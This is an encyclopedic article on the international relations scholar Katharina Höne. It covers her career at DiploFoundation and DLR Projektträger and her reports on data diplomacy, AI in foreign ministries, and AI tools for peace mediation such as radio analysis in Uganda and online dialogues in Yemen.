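# Katharina Höne: career and work on artificial intelligence and diplomacy

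## Education, posts and present role

Katharina E. Höne is an international relations scholar who writes about data, artificial intelligence (AI) and diplomacy. She researched and taught at DiploFoundation, a Swiss-Maltese organisation that trains diplomats, and was its Director of Research until July 2023. She then moved to DLR Projektträger, a German agency that manages and advises on research programmes. She works there on science diplomacy, which uses science in diplomacy and diplomacy to support scientific cooperation.

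People who study AI in diplomacy mostly know Höne for the reports she wrote at DiploFoundation, some of them for Finland's foreign ministry. Her main readers were ministries of foreign affairs (MFAs). She came to the subject fairly early. ITIF's *Katharina Höne*, a profile page of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, lists an event on AI and diplomacy held on 28 January 2019. The organisers wrote in their announcement that the subject had so far had little sustained attention. Organisers often make that claim about their own topic, but Höne had already co-led a research project on data and diplomacy, and her work on AI in peace mediation came out the same year.

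### DiploFoundation

The governments of Malta and Switzerland set up DiploFoundation, and both still had seats on its board in 2023. A former Maltese ambassador to the United Nations (UN) was president of the board that year, and Switzerland's permanent representative to the UN in Geneva was vice-president, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). DiploFoundation is a small organisation, with an income of about 3.1 million euros and 51 staff and associates, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They work remotely or from offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington.

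DiploFoundation mainly trains and supports officials and institutions, often from smaller or poorer countries, so that they can take part in international policy. Its courses are mainly for diplomats, but academics, journalists and activists also enrol. In a typical online course, up to 30 people read a lecture text each week and comment on it line by line, the lecturer answers in the margins, and everyone meets for a live discussion at the end of the week. Courses usually last eight weeks, and DiploFoundation estimates that they take five to seven hours of study a week. It ran 16 certificate courses in 2023 and 30 in 2024, and several of the new ones were on AI. It also offers a master's degree in contemporary diplomacy with the University of Malta.

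Much of DiploFoundation's work is for governments that cannot keep a specialist for every technical negotiation. More than 800 Mexican diplomats have taken its online courses since 2004. In June 2023 it taught digital governance to 48 people from 38 countries' missions to the UN in New York. That year it also trained 56 Ethiopian officials, who drafted a digital diplomacy strategy for their country as an exercise. A researcher there writes for people who may have to use the findings in a negotiation.

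"Digital diplomacy" means both the use of digital tools in diplomacy and diplomacy about digital questions. Höne gave a short history of the term in *I would hope that the future of digital diplomacy is less naïve*, a written interview of 10 September 2023 for CEBRI-Journal, the journal of the Brazilian Center for International Relations. In the 2000s and early 2010s, she said, foreign ministries worried about being behind and felt they had to be on social media. What she calls the "tech-lash" followed in the mid-2010s, when people realised how much power the big technology companies had gathered and how much harm social media could do. She criticises diplomats for asking about the rules and assumptions built into these tools only after that.

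### Education

Höne took a master's degree in diplomatic studies at the University of Leicester, where Geoff Berridge, now an emeritus professor, taught her diplomacy. She told CEBRI-Journal that he always reminded students that consensus is different from unanimity, because nobody has to agree aloud as long as nobody objects in time. DiploFoundation later listed both of them as senior fellows.

Her doctorate, from the Department of International Politics at Aberystwyth University in Wales, is in international relations theory and, judging by its abstract, does not concern computers. Scholars in the field routinely write that a state wants or fears something. In *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, Hone (2015) argues that the state is a real social structure but that its personhood is a metaphor people use to make the structure intelligible. (Aberystwyth catalogues her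 without the umlaut, and other sites write "Hoene".) In her account, only human beings act, alone or in groups, and the idea of the state as a person becomes relevant when they produce and reproduce that structure. She disagrees with Alexander Wendt, a leading theorist of international relations, who argued that talk of what states want or fear is literally true and that states really are persons, with a psychology.

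Diplomats and scholars do talk about angry or humiliated states, and Höne does not want to discard that talk. She draws on constructionist psychology, which looks for the self and its emotions in the way people speak. If emotions arise in discourse, a theorist can study the emotions of states without supposing that a state has a mind. She also rejects the usual opposition between emotion and reason and treats emotions as a form of knowledge. Wendt wrote that anarchy, the absence of any government above states, "is what states make of it". Höne writes that anarchy is what *we* make of it, which returns the responsibility to people.

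Toni Erskine and Andrew Linklater supervised the thesis, and Aberystwyth awarded the degree on 14 July 2015.

### From trainer to Director of Research

The earliest DiploFoundation title on record for Höne is trainer and lecturer. It appears in *The 7th Model ASEM*, Senge's interview with her for the youth magazine Orange. The two met in Ulaanbaatar at a simulation of the Asia-Europe Meeting (ASEM) for students and young professionals. Senge calls her a doctor, so the interview took place after July 2015, probably in 2016, when Mongolia hosted the actual ASEM summit.

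She next worked as a research associate in diplomacy and global governance. The Center for Data Innovation's undated profile *Katharina Höne* gives her that title when she and her colleague Barbara Rosen Jacobson were leading the data diplomacy project for the Finnish ministry. She was also teaching a good deal and had developed two online courses.

By January 2019 her title had probably changed again. ITIF's page, which lists the event of 28 January 2019, is headed "Senior Lecturer, Researcher, and Project Manager". The biography on the page still calls her a research associate and matches the Center for Data Innovation's almost word for word, so evidently someone updated only the heading.

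Höne seems to have become Director of Research by 2021 or soon after. *Katharina Höne*, a profile on the Israeli site of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, lists her in that post and names publications from 2018 to 2021. CEBRI-Journal states that she held the post "until July 2023". The journal published the interview about two months later but mentions no new employer.

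DiploFoundation's annual report for 2023, published in 2024, lists Höne among its 23 senior fellows, outside experts who support its work. It describes her as a researcher on diplomacy and technology and a scientific officer at her new employer, DLR Projektträger. The report for 2024, published in 2025, repeats the entry unchanged. She therefore most likely joined the German agency between the summer of 2023 and some point in 2024.

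None of these biographies mentions a university teaching post. The teaching they describe is training for diplomats and officials.

### Why the profiles disagree

Online profiles of Höne can easily mislead readers about her present job, because each looks current when read alone. The Center for Data Innovation still lists her as a research associate, as does *Katharina Hoene*, a profile on the site of RegHorizon, a firm that organises conferences on AI policy. The Böll Foundation describes her in the present tense as Director of Research.

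Höne was Director of Research at DiploFoundation until July 2023, according to the dated biography in CEBRI-Journal. The Böll Foundation's biography gives this as her current post, but it is plainly an older version of the same text, with the same opening phrase, list of interests and clients. The research-associate profiles are older still, since they describe the data diplomacy project as under way, and ITIF gave her a more senior title by the time of the 2019 event. Two later DiploFoundation annual reports list her as an employee of a German agency, and DiploFoundation would hardly describe its own Director of Research that way.

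In the same reports, DiploFoundation puts an asterisk beside everyone who also belongs to its lecturing team. In the 2023 report 12 of the 23 senior fellows have one, and in the 2024 report 10 of 21 do. Höne has none in either, and she is also missing from the separate lists of lecturers and guest lecturers. This is thin evidence, and she may well have given occasional talks, but it suggests that she stopped teaching regularly at DiploFoundation when she left its staff, and that the fellowship is a looser affiliation.

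### DLR Projektträger

DLR is the German Aerospace Center, but Höne's part of it is a *Projektträger*, a project management agency that runs research and innovation programmes for ministries and other public clients. DLR's *Research funding & knowledge management* describes the agency as a service provider for research, education and innovation, with sites in Bonn and Berlin. It is far larger than DiploFoundation. b2match's *SWII 2026*, the listing for a technology event in Zurich in February 2026, lists it as having around 1,600 employees and the widest range of topics of any German agency of its kind, from health to the environment.

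DLR Projektträger has hosted the German research ministry's office for international cooperation for 30 years, according to the agency's *International Bureau*. Science diplomacy is a newer part of its work, and the agency's *Science diplomacy* dates its Science Diplomacy Academy to 2021.

The most recent source on Höne's role is DLR Projektträger's interview with her and her colleague Maria Josten, *Developing strategies for resilient scientific cooperation worldwide*. It looks back on a conference held in Copenhagen in December 2025, so it dates from that month or later. The agency places both women in a unit called "International Strategies and Instruments". The title "scientific officer" does not appear in the interview, but nothing there conflicts with it.

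Höne's answers give a fair idea of what such an officer does. For the European Commission, the team was studying how science diplomacy works in Central Asia. With European partners, it had built a free online course on science diplomacy, which more than 6,000 people have used. The agency also has an online tool called OPERATE, which uses a series of questions, such as who the partner is and what the technology could do, to help universities and funders weigh the benefits and risks of a planned foreign collaboration. Höne said that scientists and policymakers regularly misunderstand each other, so the team also does a lot of training, in which both groups learn together how to explain complicated things briefly. She says "we" throughout, so it is impossible to tell which of these projects are mainly hers.

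Much of this work is again capacity development, now for scientists as well as officials. *Science Diplomacy Capacity Building* (Höne, Josten and colleagues, 2024) defines this for science diplomacy as building the knowledge and skills that let countries, organisations and individuals work effectively where science meets international relations. Höne is the first of ten authors on this policy brief, written for the EU Science Diplomacy Alliance, a network of research and training bodies. The brief draws on a survey sent to 44 members and partners in February 2024, of whom 55% replied, and is not a statement of her personal views. Höne and her co-authors warn that not every member agrees with every point. Josten chairs the alliance's working group on the subject (EU Science Diplomacy Alliance, *Task Force on Capacity Building*).

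AI has become a minor part of her documented work. In the interview, Josten brings it up as a technology open to both good and bad uses, and Höne does not mention it. She discusses tech diplomacy, which she describes as a dialogue between states and large technology companies such as Meta and Google. Her team has run a course on it for young decision-makers with the Asia-Europe Foundation, which is also a partner of DiploFoundation.

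She also wrote about tech diplomacy in an article for the journal *Global Policy*, under her new affiliation. According to the EU Science Diplomacy Alliance's *Sharing the Same Playground*, she drew on the strategies of Australia, Denmark, Germany, Malta, Switzerland and the UK, and on the views of practitioners, to study how diplomats talk about their relationship with tech companies. Some keep to the established format, in which governments, firms and civil society discuss internet questions together. Others suggest that the relationship itself is changing more deeply. Höne proposes understanding this shift as a "recognition game" between diplomats and companies. Her method is close to that of her thesis, written ten years earlier. In both, she starts from the words people use about a powerful body and asks what standing those words give it.

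## Reports on data, AI and digital foreign policy

Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs commissioned two reports from Höne and her colleagues at DiploFoundation, one on big data and one on AI. They came out within a year of each other, and the second reused a good deal of the first.

### Data diplomacy (2018)

By 2018 companies were using large data sets to improve their products and raise their revenue, but only some foreign ministries and international organisations had tentatively begun to use them. In *Data Diplomacy: Updating Diplomacy to the Big Data Era*, Höne and Rosen Jacobson's team asked what diplomats could do with such data, and how ministries would have to change their work, procedures and structure to use it. DiploFoundation presented the report on 8 February 2018. At the presentation, two UN inspectors led a debate on how diplomats manage data and knowledge, according to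 the Joint Inspection Unit's *JIU participation in a debate on data and knowledge management* (2018).

"Big data" is hard to define, and Höne and her co-authors considered two common approaches. The first describes the data by a series of Vs: volume, velocity (how fast it appears), variety and, in later versions, veracity (accuracy). The second looks at what analysts can learn from a large body of information but not from a small one. However, analysts can find patterns in almost any data set, so the co-authors point out that this approach makes it hard to tell when data becomes "big". They chose a narrower definition: data that accumulates automatically, usually for a purpose other than the diplomat's. For example, a phone company keeps records to bill its customers, but an aid agency might use them to see where people went after a flood.

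They concentrated on four sources: the traces people leave when they use digital services, online content, physical sensors such as satellites, and texts produced by ministries and international bodies. The last fits the definition poorly, since someone has to write an embassy report. They concede that some technical definitions would exclude such texts, but kept them because diplomats could gain so much from analysing them. An earlier DiploFoundation blog post, which a Serbian site republished as BIDD's *Big data*, had listed crowdsourced data instead. Text was the better choice for this readership, because foreign ministries produce a great deal of it.

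In an imaginary case in the report, a diplomat from "Alphaland" is preparing a trade mission to "Betastan" and wants to know what people there think of her country. Twitter is popular in Betastan, so she looks at tweets from there that mention Alphaland. Twitter's complete feed is very expensive, and its live feed gives only a sample. Its search service returns at most 5,000 tweets per keyword, but she only needs the current mood, so she searches the past seven days. A data scientist from the ministry's data diplomacy unit helps her collect the tweets. The report advises ministries to begin any analysis as she does, with a question, and only then look for data.

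Her result could still mislead her badly, because people who tweet are not a fair sample of Betastan's population. According to the blog post, big data may represent only the young and wealthy, who use the internet most. Another concern in the post is that outside companies and organisations hold most of the useful data sets, and ministries may lack the skill to ask good questions of the data or keep it secure. The post also lists some fairly practical uses. Consular staff could locate citizens in an emergency, aid workers could check whether help reaches the right people, and lawyers could use satellite images as evidence.

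At the project's first seminar, held before the final report, experts recommended that ministries train their staff, make their existing data easier to find, and always combine data analysis with traditional expertise. They also wanted countries to agree on common formats. Much of this is routine work that doesn't require a data scientist.

Höne said at a conference in October 2018 that people often call for better training for statisticians, but that policymakers and diplomats need just as much attention (Digital Watch's *Data and diplomats* (2018)).

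### AI and diplomacy (2019)

DiploFoundation had started discussing AI before the data report was published. In 2018, Höne took part in a workshop at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. The workshop took its themes from a discussion DiploFoundation had held in Malta in November 2017. In January 2019 DiploFoundation published *Mapping the Challenges and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence for the Conduct of Diplomacy*.

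Höne is the first of the report's six named authors. She wrote the opening chapter, the conclusion and most of chapters 2 and 3. DiploFoundation's data team wrote section 3.2, and Lee Hibbard and Marília Maciel wrote the chapter on human rights.

Höne divides the subject using a scheme from Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation's founding director, which the data project had also used. AI can be a tool for diplomats, such as a chatbot that answers travellers' questions for a consulate. It can be a topic they negotiate about, such as autonomous weapons, because governments disagree about what limits to put on them. It can also change the environment they work in by shifting power between countries, for instance towards the few that produce it. An article in HuffPost had made a similar point about data, that access to the main internet cables now matters to a country's position much as access to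 oil pipelines did.

These headings overlap. Machine translation, for example, is a tool for an embassy, but it becomes a topic once governments argue about whose languages it handles badly. The scheme is still useful because people often mean quite different things by "AI and diplomacy". Within months, Corneliu Bjola, who studies digital diplomacy at Oxford, cited the report on how loosely people used the terms in *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute in October 2019. He also complained there that academic work on the subject was slow and had no clear focus.

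The report borrows a second scheme, with two categories, from science diplomacy. When AI takes the place of science, one category includes negotiators who use software to prepare for talks, and the other includes those who arrange joint AI research between two countries. The scheme has no obvious place for AI as a force that changes the balance of power, so Kurbalija's version covers more.

Höne also distinguishes three degrees of reliance on AI. Assisted intelligence helps a person do a task, augmented intelligence takes over parts of it, and automated intelligence does all of it with little or no human involvement. When a minister needs a speech, for example, assisted intelligence finds the minister's earlier remarks for the speechwriter, augmented intelligence drafts passages for the speechwriter to rewrite, and automated intelligence writes the whole speech for the minister to deliver.

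The report's case study of AI as a tool is about natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to handle written and spoken language. This suits diplomats, who spend much of their day on texts and speeches. One early adopter named in the report is the Open Source Unit, which the UK's Foreign Office set up in 2016 to work with publicly available information. Its software takes in hundreds of thousands of news sources in many languages, translates them into English and shows the results as a live feed, as one of its officials explained in GovInsider's *Meet the UK's 'Data Diplomat'*. Diplomats get quick reports from a region, including from very local publications that few people in London could read, but somebody still has to decide which publications to believe.

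The authors make three recommendations to MFAs:

- They should develop input indicators for their work on AI. An input indicator measures what an organisation puts into a task, such as money or staff time.
- They should give everyone in the ministry a basic understanding of AI.
- They should set up a small "AI and big data unit" that is free to experiment, with champions for the subject in other departments.

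Counting inputs is a modest goal, but a foreign ministry would struggle to measure results. A negotiator may work faster and still reach a bad agreement.

The report argues that AI may disrupt a great deal but that "we need diplomacy more than ever", because countries with very different approaches to AI will have to understand each other (USC Center on Public Diplomacy). Its intended readers were diplomats, who may have welcomed this view of their profession, but the argument is reasonable.

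### The launch and Lorenz's objection

More than 150 people came to the launch on 28 January 2019, according to *Event Recap* by Höne and Eline Chivot, then an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation. The Center hosted the event with DiploFoundation.

Speakers disagreed about whom AI would help. Andrew-Tony Camilleri, a technical attaché for Malta in Brussels, thought it could make small states more equal. Malta's foreign affairs department had one person to examine proposals from the European Commission where other countries had two or three, and software could do some of the reading. Richard Stirling of the consultancy Oxford Insights agreed that AI might reduce inequality between states, but worried that it could also entrench the gap between countries that produce AI and countries that only use it. Both could easily be right, since Malta's official might get through more proposals but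 depend on a foreign company's software.

Arnaud Gaspart described how Belgium's foreign ministry was already working with AI, including chatbots for consular questions. He saw a limit to AI's use in negotiations, where switching off the phone can be the best way to make progress.

Philippe Lorenz, who led work on AI and foreign policy at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, made the sharpest criticism of the report's advice. He said one small unit could not handle everything related to AI. He argued that ministries would have to reorganise, take more risks and find people who could bring AI into their ordinary work, and he doubted that the public sector's usual recruitment would find them.

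The report partly addresses this. It recommends training for the whole ministry and champions in other departments, so the unit was not meant to work alone. Someone in the trade department who understands both trade and AI could tell the unit what her colleagues need. But the unit would "complement" the existing structure, which Lorenz wanted to change. Champions and basic training also don't address recruitment, so a ministry could follow all three recommendations and still have nobody who can build or buy a decent system.

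About a week after the disagreement, Lorenz moderated one of the two discussion groups at another DiploFoundation event on the subject, in Geneva (Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence and diplomacy* (2019)).

### General-purpose language models

At the launch, Höne said that discussions of AI and diplomacy are always about specialised AI, meaning systems that do one particular task. This was a sensible correction in January 2019, when many people associated AI with science fiction, but it quickly went out of date. In June 2020 OpenAI released a test version of GPT-3, a language model that could attempt almost any writing task in English.

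Höne's next reports covered multilateral diplomacy after COVID-19 (2020) and digital foreign policy (2021). She discussed GPT-3 in a September 2020 blog post (Höne, in *GPT-3 for diplomacy?*). She expected diplomats to use such tools to search legal documents and summarise long texts, and thought that custom applications would soon be within easy reach. She also expected GPT-3 to produce a believable imitation of a speech by Jacinda Ardern or Donald Trump, but doubted that the speech would be any good as diplomacy. She thought it would probably lack overall coherence, miss historical references that suited the occasion, and fail to reflect the relations between countries, which a good speech often only hints at.

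Her reason was that GPT-3 predicts the next word without understanding what words mean. She cited a paper by its developers, who suggested that adding more text and computing power would eventually reach its limits. Her "hunch" was that diplomacy needed more specialised systems. She said that she and her colleagues had not been able to test GPT-3.

DiploFoundation had built an alternative, the Speech Generator, for diplomats who work on digital policy and cybersecurity. The user first chooses an opinion on each of several topics. Separate small algorithms then do the tasks of a human speechwriter: one picks out keywords, another recommends paragraphs on a topic, and another summarises them. If the resulting speech is wrong, the user can go back and adjust the process. Höne presented the tool as an illustration, not a finished product.

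The hunch was mostly wrong, because developers kept adding text, computing power and new training methods, and general-purpose models became able to keep track of long documents and write coherent speeches. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists speech drafting first among the uses of AI in diplomatic work. It also lists analysing video of UN Security Council debates, sorting consular emails, spotting early signs of conflict and simulating negotiations. In 2019, each of these tasks would have seemed to need a separate system.

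Höne was right that ministries would want custom applications and to value a process the user can inspect. Michael Street of NATO had similarly said at the launch that a commander should be able to question the reasoning behind a machine's recommendation. A general-purpose model writes a better speech than the Speech Generator could, but it is harder to find out why the speech contains a particular sentence.

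Her distinction between augmentation and automation has lasted better. She thought that neither diplomats nor speechwriters would lose their jobs to AI soon, and the Belfer Center also expects AI to remain a tool for diplomats, at least in the short term. Speakers on a later panel about AI and negotiation said much the same, and one warned that models trained in a single language had misrepresented negotiators' views (Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*). SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government, went a little further in a 2022 study with the Federal Foreign Office. Its researchers thought AI might become indispensable for preparing and conducting negotiations, mainly because it can supply scenarios and forecasts, although they doubted that some features of a negotiation would ever be quantified. Höne had meanwhile looked at AI in peace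 mediation, where the human part matters even more.

### What ministries have done since

Foreign ministries now use AI for ordinary tasks, from border control to issuing visas, according to Global Challenges' *Diplomatic Relations, Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Threats* (2025). Data diplomacy has also continued since the project ended. *La diplomatie à l'heure de la science des données*, a 2023 report from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, describes the turn towards it in the United States, Japan, Singapore, Germany and France.

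The disagreement between Höne and Lorenz about organisation is, in effect, still going on. Germany has set up data labs in its federal ministries, which look like the small unit Höne recommended. SWP's researchers also called for a data strategy for all of foreign policy. The Belfer Center wants the US State Department to build a secure AI system for the entire department and teach its staff to use AI. That is closer to Lorenz on scale, but the call for staff training matches the 2019 report. Of that report's three recommendations, basic training for everyone has probably held up best. It matters much more now that any official can paste a confidential document into a chatbot than it did when only specialists used AI.

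A good small example comes from Finland itself, whose foreign ministry has built OpenEval, an AI tool that helps officials and the public search its evaluations of development projects (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Harnessing AI for Efficient Use of Evaluation Evidence*). The findings had been scattered across many reports, the same kind of problem that experts had raised at the data project's first seminar. According to the OECD's *Using AI to make the most of evaluation evidence in Finland*, the ministry put particular emphasis on developing its own staff's skills. The tool came from the unit responsible for development evaluation, whose staff knew what was in the reports and who needed them. This is roughly what champions were meant to achieve in the 2019 report, and it supports Lorenz's view that AI has to become part of a ministry's ordinary work.

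In 2026 the Finnish foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, announced an expert group on what AI means for the country's foreign and security policy (Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *Foreign Minister Valtonen to appoint expert group*). Patrik Gayer of the company NestAI chairs it, and its seven other members include Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the economist Luis Garicano. The members come from companies, universities and research institutes, and a secretariat at the ministry supports them. Because the group is temporary and made up of outsiders, it leaves open how a ministry should organise its own staff.

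The group deals mainly with what Kurbalija calls the environment: the balance of power, state sovereignty and Finland's position among other states. Valtonen said these questions had received less attention than AI's effects on the economy and work. Seven years earlier, her ministry had commissioned a report that dealt with some of them. She asked the group for recommendations by the end of November 2026.

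## Work on AI in peace mediation

Höne studied peace mediation more closely than other branches of diplomacy. In 2019 DiploFoundation published her report *Mediation and Artificial Intelligence*. She returned to the subject in April 2022 with *An Algorithm for Peace?*, a commentary for the Tel Aviv office of the Heinrich Böll Foundation.

### What a mediator does

A mediator helps the parties to a conflict reach an agreement they all accept, but cannot impose one. Mediation starts only when the parties ask an outsider for help or accept an offer of it, according to the definition in Hellmüller's *Knowledge production on mediation* (2023). Some mediators are famous, such as Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general who tried to mediate in Syria in 2012, but Höne points out that most mediation happens out of public view and that non-governmental organisations (NGOs) do some of it.

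Consent matters partly because the parties have to live with the agreement and carry it out, and research suggests that solutions from outside are less likely to last, according to a 2020 post in the series *Mediation Perspectives*.

Trust matters because the parties tell a mediator things they would not say in public or to each other. If one side suspects that its private remarks are reaching the other, it will probably stop making them. In *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)* (2022), Andreas Hirblinger, a peace researcher in Geneva, describes mediators as information brokers who build trust by giving each side information that reduces its uncertainty.

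### Four uses of AI

Hirblinger counted Höne's 2019 report among a few noteworthy contributions to a subject that researchers had barely studied. He cited it for the observation that people in the field tend to associate AI with deepfakes and autonomous weapons, and for the argument that mediators need software to analyse the large amounts of data that conflicts now produce.

Höne's 2022 commentary also begins with autonomous weapons. She takes the dangers seriously but thinks they have drawn attention away from what AI could do for peace. She lists four areas where mediators could use AI.

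In background research, the software answers questions about documents such as past agreements and reports, and the mediator uses the answers to prepare for a meeting or draft a clause. One example is Akord.ai, a chatbot that the NGO Conflict Dynamics International trained on 1,500 documents about Sudan, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024). Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025), a report based on roundtables with mediators and technology companies, suggests a shared database for long conflicts such as the one in Cyprus. Sixty years of negotiations there have produced an unwieldy mass of records, and myths can develop about what the parties agreed in earlier rounds.

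Another use is to understand the conflict and the parties. Software can analyze news, social media posts or the mediator's own notes to show what each party wants. In *Machine Learning for Mediation in Armed Conflicts* (2021), Arana-Catania, van Lier and Procter tried this with notes from the UN envoy's meetings with the parties to the war in Yemen. The mediation team chose the main topics, and the researchers used existing software to sort the notes by topic and estimate how far apart the parties were. The two groups then interpreted the resulting charts together. Hirblinger points out that this kind of software defines a position in terms of language. A party could, however, start using friendlier words without giving anything up.

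AI could also help include people who are not at the talks. Software summarises the worries people express in radio programmes, social media posts or answers to a mediator's questions, and the mediator can then raise them with the parties. Höne gives this use the most space, because practitioners argue that a successful process takes account of everyone the conflict affects.

The last area is monitoring an agreement. Software searches satellite images and other geographic data for signs of a violation, which monitors can check and raise with the parties. Dialogue Action describes how this might work in Yemen, where local radio often reports fighting. Software could search the reports for places that recur, and analysts could then look for shelling in satellite images of those places. Software could also prevent double counting. In Ukraine, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation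 in Europe found that one incident could look like several violations when several sensors picked it up.

*Mediation Perspectives* considered three uses similar to Höne's and found that the need for consent severely limits two of them: analysing social media to understand the conflict and gauging the opinions of the wider population. A rebel leader who claims to speak for a region is unlikely to welcome a mediator who asks its people directly. The need for consent limits background research less, because a mediator can do it without involving the parties.

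### Radio in Uganda

Höne's main example is a pilot by UN Global Pulse, the UN's unit for experiments with big data. In Uganda's 2014 census, 55% of households named radio as their main source of information, and only 7% named the internet. Many people phone in to talk shows, but no small team could listen to every station in every language. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda*, describe the process:

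1. Small computers with FM antennas picked up broadcasts in Kampala, the capital, and Gulu, in the north.
2. Software deleted music and anything else that was not speech.
3. Speech-recognition software turned the rest into text. It got about 50 words in 100 right in Luganda, and 60 in Acholi.
4. A filter searched the text for keywords. For health, it looked for words such as *omusawo* (doctor) but rejected passages with *okulya obulamu*, which literally means "eating life" and is an expression for enjoying oneself.
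5. Analysts listened to the original recording of each match and discarded the irrelevant ones. They translated the rest into English and labelled them by topic and type of speaker.

People still did much of the work. By the time of the 2017 report, the analysts had reviewed 80,166 matches, of which about 96% were irrelevant. Adverts alone made up 23%. The analysts therefore listened to about 25 clips for each useful one.

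The findings were sometimes valuable. When refugees from South Sudan began arriving in large numbers in July 2016, the broadcasts showed that Ugandans largely accepted them but worried about disease, farmland and firewood. In August, the tool picked up rumours of cholera in refugee settlements two days before the government announced an outbreak. A study of malaria was mostly inconclusive, partly because people seldom discussed the disease on air. Luganda also has no specific word for it, so the filter had to search for "fever".

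The callers were not a fair sample of Ugandans either. Men phoned in much more often than women, and the poorest people might not be able to afford the call.

Höne quotes a later report on the project by Hidalgo-Sanchis (2018), in *Experimenting with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence to Support Peace and Security*. By then the team had mapped the programmes of 92 stations, about a third of the country's total. Language was still a problem. The Acholi term for "refugee" literally means "runners of problems", so a search for refugees also returned conversations about athletes.

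Neither report describes a peace negotiation. The UN wanted the tool for development, humanitarian work and early warning of conflict. The pilot is therefore evidence that software can help find public concerns in radio broadcasts, but not that knowing about them helps a mediator get a better agreement. Nakatumba-Nabende, Mukiibi and colleagues later applied the method to health research in *Machine Learning Analysis of Radio Data to Uncover Community Perceptions* (2024), using Ugandan broadcasts to study why people hesitated to take Ebola vaccines.

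### The online dialogue with Yemenis

The Yemen example comes from an actual mediation. On 8 and 9 June 2020, the office of Martin Griffiths, the UN's special envoy, held three hours of live online discussion with Yemenis about a nationwide ceasefire, the political process, and humanitarian and economic measures. Over 500 people took part, according to the office's press release of 10 June (OSESGY's *UN Special Envoy's office for Yemen concludes first online mass consultations* (2020)). A reprint of a later interview with Griffiths puts the number at over 650, mostly from civil society (InsuranceNewsNet's *Concerns and hopes of Yemenis at heart of UN plans*). The press release is the better source because the office that ran the event published it at the time.

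According to OSESGY, the software let one person converse with up to 1,000 people at once. The envoy's team wrote the questions, participants answered, and the software sorted the answers to identify the main opinions. Hirblinger also describes a prototype for this kind of dialogue, in which participants vote on each other's answers. Algorithms then estimate overall support from a limited number of votes, and the moderators review the results before the next round.

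Arabic dialects caused considerable difficulty, and the developers had to refine the language software to handle them. Participants also needed an internet connection, and because most came from civil society, they could not represent the whole country. Hirblinger writes that the results could inform the envoy's approach, not that they changed it.

### Pilots and routine use

In 2022 Höne emphasised that all these examples were pilots or proofs of concept, and that nobody yet used such tools routinely in mediation. Several years earlier, UNDG's *Using Machine Learning to Accelerate Sustainable Development Solutions in Uganda* had described the Ugandan radio tool as "fully operational", but for development work rather than mediation.

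Online dialogues have since come closest to routine use. CMI, a Finnish peace organisation, held digital dialogues in Sudan in 2023 and in Yemen in 2024 and 2025. The UN has also used language software to analyse public opinion in Libya, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Hirblinger, Brummer and Kufus (2024) write in *Leveraging digital methods in the quest for peaceful futures* that mediation "now commonly entails" information- and data-driven methods, although these methods include much more than AI.

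Most other uses still seem to be at an early stage. Dialogue Action called for pilot projects in 2025. In a 2026 report for the US think tank CSIS, *AI and the Future of Mediation*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds advised mediators to begin with a narrow pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios. CMI (2025) was still turning its principles for using AI into a code for the field. In April 2026 it joined the UN and a Norwegian institute in a webinar on whether AI can make mediation more inclusive (PRIO's *Can AI make peace mediation more inclusive?* (2026)). Training is fairly new too. In August 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation and the Conflux Center, which teaches conflict resolution, were preparing an online course on AI for September (Open Knowledge Foundation's *Peacemaking and conflict mediation* (2026)).

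Mediators may well use ordinary chatbots more than any of these specialised tools. Dialogue Action recommends basic training in writing prompts so that mediators can make better use of existing software. But private use of chatbots is hard to count, so Höne's judgement still holds for most of her list, with online dialogues as a partial exception.

### Trust in the tool

Höne argues that AI could affect trust in two opposite ways. A mediator who brings in a new tool will probably have to persuade the parties to trust it as well. However, she calls it "conceivable" that the parties would begin to trust each other if they helped to develop and run a tool that monitors their agreement.

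Dialogue Action warns that a biased recommendation could destroy confidence in both the process and the mediator, particularly if someone could independently prove the bias. Human mediators are biased too, but their bias is harder to prove because it is harder to repeat the same test on a person.

Dialogue Action suggests that the parties to a conflict could design a forecasting tool together, but says both would need full access to the data behind it. Otherwise, uncertainty about how the tool works could make the conflict worse. It also suggests putting the same question to several models with different training data and letting the parties examine the answers together. Hirblinger similarly wants the parties to help design the software and interpret its results, so that they learn how each side came to believe what it does. He expects some to hesitate because they would have to reveal how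 they really think.

None of these proposals includes an example of warring parties building such a tool. Two armies that can agree on what counts as a violation, and share the data to detect one, may already trust each other a good deal, so joint work on a tool is more likely to strengthen a fragile ceasefire than to produce one.

### Whether AI could replace a mediator

Höne wrote that AI could help mediators but "never" replace them. In the terms of her report on AI and diplomacy, she expected assisted and augmented intelligence but not full automation.

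Atalan and colleagues came to much the same conclusion after a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. They want AI to support work that mediators control, and they report that trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation were central concerns. Dialogue Action gives more specific reasons for keeping people in charge. A quick proposal may come before leaders are ready to accept it or able to persuade their supporters to do so. Enemies also build relationships by exchanging views, so software that collects those views separately could skip this most important part of the process. A mediator sometimes makes progress by withholding information or telling a partial truth, which people may accept from a person but not from a machine.

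Hirblinger agrees that people will stay involved, but he objects to treating human and machine intelligence as separate. He criticises both the "machine hubris" of expecting robots to make peace and the "human hubris" of seeing mediation as an old craft in which technology hardly matters. In his view, conflicts now produce so much data that mediators increasingly depend on software, which in turn depends on people to set it up and interpret the results. The software also influences what mediators notice. For example, a mediator using a program that measures public sentiment may pay more attention to sentiment than to arguments.

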